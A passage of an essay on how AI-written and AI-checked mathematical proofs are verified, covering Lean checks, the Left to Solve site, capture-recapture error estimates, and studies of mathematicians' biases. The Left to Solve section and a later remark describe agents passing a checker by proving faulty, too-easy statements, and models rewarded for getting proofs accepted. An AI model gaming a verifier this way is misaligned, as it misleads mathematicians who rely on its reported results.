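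None of these checks explains why the proof works. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years. Tao placed it at the undigested end of a range of AI-assisted results announced that day, which also included a readable argument about fluid equations. The lack of a paper does prevent anyone from mistaking the Lean check for a check of a prose argument.

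Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note that readers had reported problems they had found using various AI models.

Here a human did the writing and AI models did the checking, so the checkers had neither seen the drafting nor shared the author's training. The speed is impressive, but Vakil's note does not establish how many of the reported problems were real, how serious they were, or whether Conrad had already noticed them. Each objection also needs checking, as with the missing bar in August.

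### Left to Solve

The website Left to Solve invites people to use AI agents on any of 45,232 open problems, and software then checks what they submit. News reports on 1 December put the number of solved problems at 2,616. The next day Richard DeMillo, a long-standing critic of formal verification, wrote in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) that thousands of the accepted submissions still needed human judgement, and that many had already turned out to address the wrong mathematical questions.

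The same difficulty arose with Aletheia's answers to Erdős's questions, where 50 of the 63 technically correct answers did not address the intended question. It is harder to prevent on Left to Solve because the collection has so many problems. At ten minutes each, comparing every formal statement with its source would take an expert about 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

Faulty statements can also make up a much larger share of the accepted solutions than of the full set, because a statement that is accidentally too easy is more likely to be proved. Suppose 2% of the 45,232 statements, about 900, are too easy in this way. If agents solve 90% of these and 4% of the rest, they solve about 2,600 in total, which is close to the reported number. About 31% of those solutions don't solve the intended problem.

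The invented percentages only show that a fault rate can be small across the whole site but large among its successes. DeMillo's post does not say how many questions were wrong, so the real share cannot be worked out from it. The post also does not show that the checking software made a mistake.

Contributors have little reason to look for faults in a statement. DeMillo notes that the site promises them a place in mathematical history for a mechanically checked result. An agent that works only to pass the check succeeds equally by proving a faulty statement or solving a famous problem. Human reviewers may therefore be most useful reading the few thousand statements that agents have already solved, starting with those that were surprisingly easy.

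### Errors that nobody has found

The public record contains only errors that someone found and reported. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 papers, or 0.4%, but the share of wrong papers in the release can't be calculated from this because nobody knows how many papers experts have read closely. Counting the shared mistake once, the one sign error would mean an error rate of 2% if careful readers had checked 50 papers, or about 0.1% if they had checked all 722.

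The proofs also get uneven attention. Several teams were checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, while an obscure paper among the 722 may have had no expert reader.

Two teams checking the same papers could estimate how many errors remain. If one team finds $a$ real errors, the other finds $b$, and $c$ of these are the same, then the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}.$$

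If one team finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 14 different errors, so about six remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

The formula assumes that an error found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. As Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies, this fails when some errors are easier to find than others. If 8 out of 40 errors are obvious to everyone, and each team has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 32, then each team will find about 11 errors, and about 8 of these will be the same. The formula then gives a total of about 15 errors instead of 40. Two AI verifiers with similar training could produce an even lower estimate, because they would probably miss the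 same subtle errors as well as find the same obvious ones.

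## What human experts add and what biases they bring

A step checker checks whether each line of a proof follows from what came before. An expert can also judge whether the proof answers the intended question, whether the result is new and whether the idea behind it makes sense. Most error rates reported so far are measured against an expert's verdict, which is assumed to be correct. Studies of mathematicians as readers suggest that this assumption holds reasonably well for ordinary proofs, but experts also have habits that can mislead them.

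### Beyond the individual steps

Around 1750 Euler proved that a solid with flat faces has $V - E + F = 2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ count its vertices, edges and faces. He took for granted that the solid had no holes or cavities. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, point out that $V - E + F$ is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside, and that mathematicians needed another century to find a definition that excludes such cases. A step checker uses whatever definition it is given, so only someone who knew which solids Euler had in mind could see that the definition was too broad. Similarly, it took experts to notice that most of Aletheia's correct answers did not answer the questions Erdős meant to ask, and that some that seemed new had already been published.

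Experts also judge how much an error matters, whereas Lean's kernel rejects any proof with an error, however trivial. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, call a proof "fixable" if experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and even mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors. They accept the theorem because they think the errors are fixable.

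The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far checking and understanding can drift apart. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by 21 November all 175,187 files had compiled and that both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted the proof. He also lists the five main theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they express the hypothesis and its generalised form for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. The Lean community's certificate covered only the classical statement. (Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, so a relative of the model that found the proof helped to check it, but the scripts are public and anyone can read the five statements.)

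His attempt to explain the proof is much less complete. He wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Lean has checked the whole argument, but a number theorist still can't follow it from beginning to end by reading the guide.

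Mathematicians seem to agree about which proofs explain a result well. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition and found extremely high agreement. The study covered only one proposition, but it suggests that an expert's judgment that "the idea makes sense" is more than personal taste. Experts also judge formal code by more than correctness. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, a case study of expert review of a largely automated formalisation, Ilin and Nugent (2026) distinguish between filling the gaps in a Lean proof and writing good code that others can reuse.

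### How mathematicians check a doubtful step

In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos bring together several studies of how experts read proofs. In one study, eight mathematicians judged short arguments and were unsure about a particular step on 77 occasions. In 15 of these cases, they wrote out a proof of the step. More often they sketched an informal argument (33 times) or tried specific examples (19 times), sometimes only one example.

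Testing a step on examples is quick and catches many errors, but it would probably miss the error in the false claim about series, because that claim holds for the most familiar examples. Among 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 43% agreed that they quite often accept a doubtful step after testing it on one or more carefully chosen examples, and 28% disagreed.

Published proofs get even less checking. In a survey of 118 mathematicians, 72% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal has published it, and 83% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to be very confident in a proof because they trust its author. The survey also found that 74% sometimes read a published proof for understanding without checking that it is correct. These habits save a lot of time, but they also mean that a proof read by a hundred people may have been checked by only a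 few.

### The effect of a famous name

People can misreport their own habits, so an experiment is better evidence than self-reports. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, asked mathematicians to rate how persuasive they found an argument, from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen half learned who had written it, and the rest saw the same text without the author's name.

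Two of the arguments fell short of ordinary proof. Timothy Gowers had argued that the decimal digits of π contain a million sevens in a row, because they appear to behave like random digits. J. E. Littlewood had offered a picture as the only proof needed for a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. The other two were conventional proofs, one from a textbook and a harder one by George Pólya. The table gives the average ratings without and with the name.

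| Argument | First experiment (190 mathematicians) | Second (71) | Third (214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of π (Gowers) | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Proof about primes (textbook) | 82 → 80 | not used | 90 → 84 |
| Proof about areas (Pólya) | not used | 79 → 79 | not used |

The famous names raised the ratings of the two informal arguments every time, by 10 to 24 points, and all six increases were statistically significant. The names did not raise the ratings of the conventional proofs. They still had an effect in the third experiment, even though participants were instructed to use only the information in the argument.

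Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that the name attached to an argument matters only if the reader is still uncertain after reading it. Their results for 194 undergraduates fit this explanation. The students had already made up their minds about the picture, and Littlewood's name did not raise their ratings of it. Many commented that their lecturers had taught them that a picture is not a proof.

Authority may still affect how experts judge real proofs. Only 60 people rated Pólya's argument, and the margin of error on the difference was about 15 points either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one for Gowers. The proofs were also short. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos predict that a name would matter for a proof that is extremely hard or that the reader has no time to work through, which describes many AI-written research proofs. In the survey of referees, 39% said that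 trust in an author quite often makes them very confident in a manuscript's proof, and 41% disagreed.

Trusting an author because of their reputation can be sensible. One participant explained that a reputable mathematician would mention any evidence against the claim. That reasoning is harder to apply to a model that was rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted.

Presentation also affects how mathematicians judge an argument. *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, describes two further experiments in which mathematicians found a visual argument significantly more persuasive when a passage of text described the picture. Language models can produce fluent explanatory text whether or not the argument is sound.

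### Disagreement about a short proof

Experts can also disagree about a proof that they all understand. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians an argument that the integral of $1/x$ is $\ln x + c$ (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). The participants believed it was a submission to the *Mathematical Gazette*, a journal of expository articles.

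The argument exchanged a limit and an integral. A proof of this kind can start from the formula

$$\int_1^x t^k\,dt = \frac{x^{k+1}-1}{k+1},$$

which holds for every $k$ except −1. As $k$ approaches −1, the right-hand side tends to $\ln x$ and $t^k$ tends to $1/t$. The result follows if the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. That isn't true in general. Take the function that equals $n$ between 0 and $1/n$ and is 0 elsewhere. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 1 for every $n$, but at each point the functions tend to 0, and the integral of 0 is 0. For the integral of $1/x$ the exchange is legitimate, but the submitted argument did not explain why.

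Twenty-nine of the mathematicians (27%) called the argument valid and 80 (73%) called it invalid. Two of them chosen at random would have agreed about 61% of the time. The graders of *The Open Proof Corpus* agreed about 90% of the time, although the proofs they graded varied far more in quality.

The researchers then told participants that another mathematician had objected to the exchange. More than 80% of each group found the objection reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said it did not invalidate the proof. So most of them had accepted the argument because they thought a proof at this level could leave the gap unfilled, not because they had overlooked it.

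Half of the applied mathematicians accepted the argument, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. Two referees from the same field may therefore share a standard, much as two models with similar training miss the same errors, so a second opinion from that field may add less than it seems to.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, report more reassuring results. They showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who largely agreed about the typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. The mathematicians also knew that colleagues might judge these two differently. But experts can disagree about more ordinary arguments too. Weber and colleagues describe two short arguments in elementary number theory that other researchers had chosen as a clearly valid proof and an invalid one. Of 20 mathematicians,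 14 accepted the first and only 12 rejected the second.

Some of the "errors" recorded in studies of AI verifiers are therefore differences in standards. A model that rejects the proof about $1/x$ gives the same verdict as most mathematicians, but it would be marked wrong if the grader were one of the 29 who accepted the proof.

### Reviewing what an AI has already accepted

An expert who receives only proofs that a verifier has passed knows the verifier's verdict on each proof before reading it. None of the experiments with mathematicians described above tested the effect of this knowledge.

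The working proof systems offer some indirect evidence of how a verifier's approval affects experts. Experts rejected most of the Erdős answers that Aletheia's verifier had accepted, so a machine's approval doesn't stop them from finding fault. QED's experts approved every proof they received. Neither evaluation included experts who judged the same proofs without knowing that a verifier had accepted them, so nobody can tell whether the earlier verdict made the experts more lenient.

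Experts are reportedly prescreening selected OpenAI manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton consider this a flagrant breach of the ethics of peer review, because the reviewers are hand-picked and know where a paper came from and what outcome to expect. Knowing the expected outcome is harder to defend than knowing who wrote the paper, which is routine for reviewers in many fields. According to Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, the evidence on whether knowing the author biases reviewers is mixed, because it seems to affect psychologists and economists but not medical researchers.

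Tanswell and Berg argue that a language model's proof is harder to check than a person's. One of their reasons is that, however reliable a model becomes, nobody can be confident that it uses the same concepts as human mathematicians. The claim also has more practical support, because readers can usually expect a human author to spend the most words on the hardest part of a proof, whereas An and colleagues saw models do the reverse. But critics made a similar objection to the computer calculations used to prove the four-colour theorem in the 1970s. Defenders replied that traditional proofs also depend on people calculating correctly, and most mathematicians now accept the theorem.

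Researchers could directly measure how a prior AI verdict affects experts. They would give mathematicians a mixture of correct and wrong proofs, tell a random half of the mathematicians that an AI verifier had accepted the proofs, and compare how often each group accepts wrong ones. Until someone does this, a simple precaution is to have experts record their own verdict before they see the machine's.

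### The social-process argument

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that no single check makes a theorem trustworthy, and that confidence grows as people read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work. Long proofs need this scrutiny because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of hiding an error, the chance of at least one error is 63%. The three were arguing against formal verification, a plan to prove computer programs correct. They thought it could never do for programs what proof does for mathematics, because nobody would read, teach or reuse such proofs.

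A mathematician interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) makes the same point about mathematics today, saying that people hope a result is correct because many others have approached it from different perspectives. The different perspectives matter because a hundred readers who trust the same journal provide little more protection than its referees did, and the surveys suggest that many readers do trust journals this way. Using a theorem in new work is a better test, because a false theorem may eventually contradict something else.

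DeMillo and Lipton restated the argument in November 2026 in response to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution. Models can now write proofs at almost no cost, but the human attention needed to absorb them is still scarce. DeMillo and Lipton make three objections to substituting a Lean certificate for that attention.

They first argue that someone must check the definitions, as Euler's formula shows. This is right, and Buzzard's first question about Lean code concerns the same problem. But they also predict that for truly interesting theorems, revising the definitions will never finally confirm that they are correct. The Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample, since Mathlib had a short formal statement of it long before the proof appeared.

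The second objection is that someone must also check the checker. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that inspecting a program is not enough to trust it, because the tools that compile and run it could also be at fault. They warn that one false statement in a shared library would let people prove anything. The bugs of 2026 make this a fair concern, but some details are wrong. A user has to trust only the kernel's check of the finished proof, not the model's reasoning. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of unrelated bugs, not a shared flaw.

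Their third objection is that even if the statement and the software are perfect, an unreadable proof may be of little use. A certificate shows only whether the proof was verified and teaches nobody a method. Rubinstein's unfinished guide supports them on this point. Still, knowing that a theorem has been verified can be valuable to people who want to build on it. In an extract from *The Proof in the Code*, Hartnett describes how proof checkers let people divide a problem into pieces, solve them separately and combine them knowing that each piece is correct.

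DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company with an important AI-written proof submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable ones, and send someone to explain the result and answer questions. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands the idea and can defend the definitions, but a poor way to find a single wrong inference in a long proof.

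By contrast, *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) explains that a long argument can span hundreds of papers and several fields, leaving only a few people in the world able to check its details, and that one error in a foundational result can undermine everything built on it. A social process works badly when so few people can take part. The paper also concedes that AI agents now write formal proofs too large for any one person to read, so a community needs to organise their review.

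*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, offers a reasonable way to reconcile the two sides. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that accepting a proof is a social process, but they did not foresee that mathematicians would come to trust the proof checker's kernel. By 2026 the usual question about a formal proof was whether its statement expressed the intended theorem.

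### Lean as an authority

Accepting a proof because a proof assistant's kernel has checked it still requires trusting the kernel. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

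Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until the argument compels belief. Lean mechanises the skeptic's part. Friedman considers this an unsatisfying substitute for human doubt, because mathematicians also sharpen their own mental pictures by trying to refute a claim. One can see that a line cannot cross a circle three times, for instance, by trying to imagine it doing so and noticing what goes wrong, but someone who reads only a certificate never makes that attempt.

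His point about authority applies equally to ordinary mathematics, since most of the surveyed mathematicians quite often believe proofs because a journal published them. The choice is usually between authorities, and Lean has the advantage that anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check.

### AI models as readers of human proofs

AI models can also check proofs that people wrote. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using them to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. They flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. For some, the models gave counterexamples to theorems as stated. Another of the five was his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem misdescribed certain functions, although the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same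 problem a few months earlier.

Using a model to look for errors in proofs is attractive mainly because a specific objection is quick to check. If a model's output shows why a lemma fails for $n = 2$, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals run such a check on each submission and pass any concrete objections to the referees.

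All five flags that Castillo-Ramirez investigated were confirmed, which is a good start, but with so small a sample, up to 45% of the models' flags could still be false at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is also almost no evidence of how many errors the models missed. Suppose he checked 36 papers. The models would have found five of six flawed papers if six contained mistakes, but only five of 18, or 28%, if half did. An error rate of half is plausible, because Weber and colleagues cite a 1972 estimate that half of published proofs contain errors. Castillo-Ramirez could not have distinguished the two cases, since he investigated only the flags, and he says he does not know how many mistakes the models missed. To find out, someone would have to read the unflagged papers closely or test the models on papers with known errors.

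Separate authorship also guarantees less here than it might seem. Michael Rozynski, a reader of his post, objected that models learn from a literature that contains mistakes, and so may miss more of them than people expect. Another reader replied that developers correct many such errors in later training, using automatic checkers and human verifiers. If a false lemma has appeared unchallenged in ten papers, a model may well have learned it as fact.

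The most prominent case is Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, introduced the draft as "so far looking good" and expressed great faith in the judgement of Brian Conrad, who had been checking it. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours. The original plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before any announcement.

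The models may not have caught anything that Conrad had missed, because Masullo was still incorporating Conrad's extensive feedback when the draft appeared. Torres, writing three days later, doesn't report whether the problems were real errors. Alpöge's proof doesn't show this either, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof. Comparing Conrad's notes with the AI reports would show which errors each had missed.
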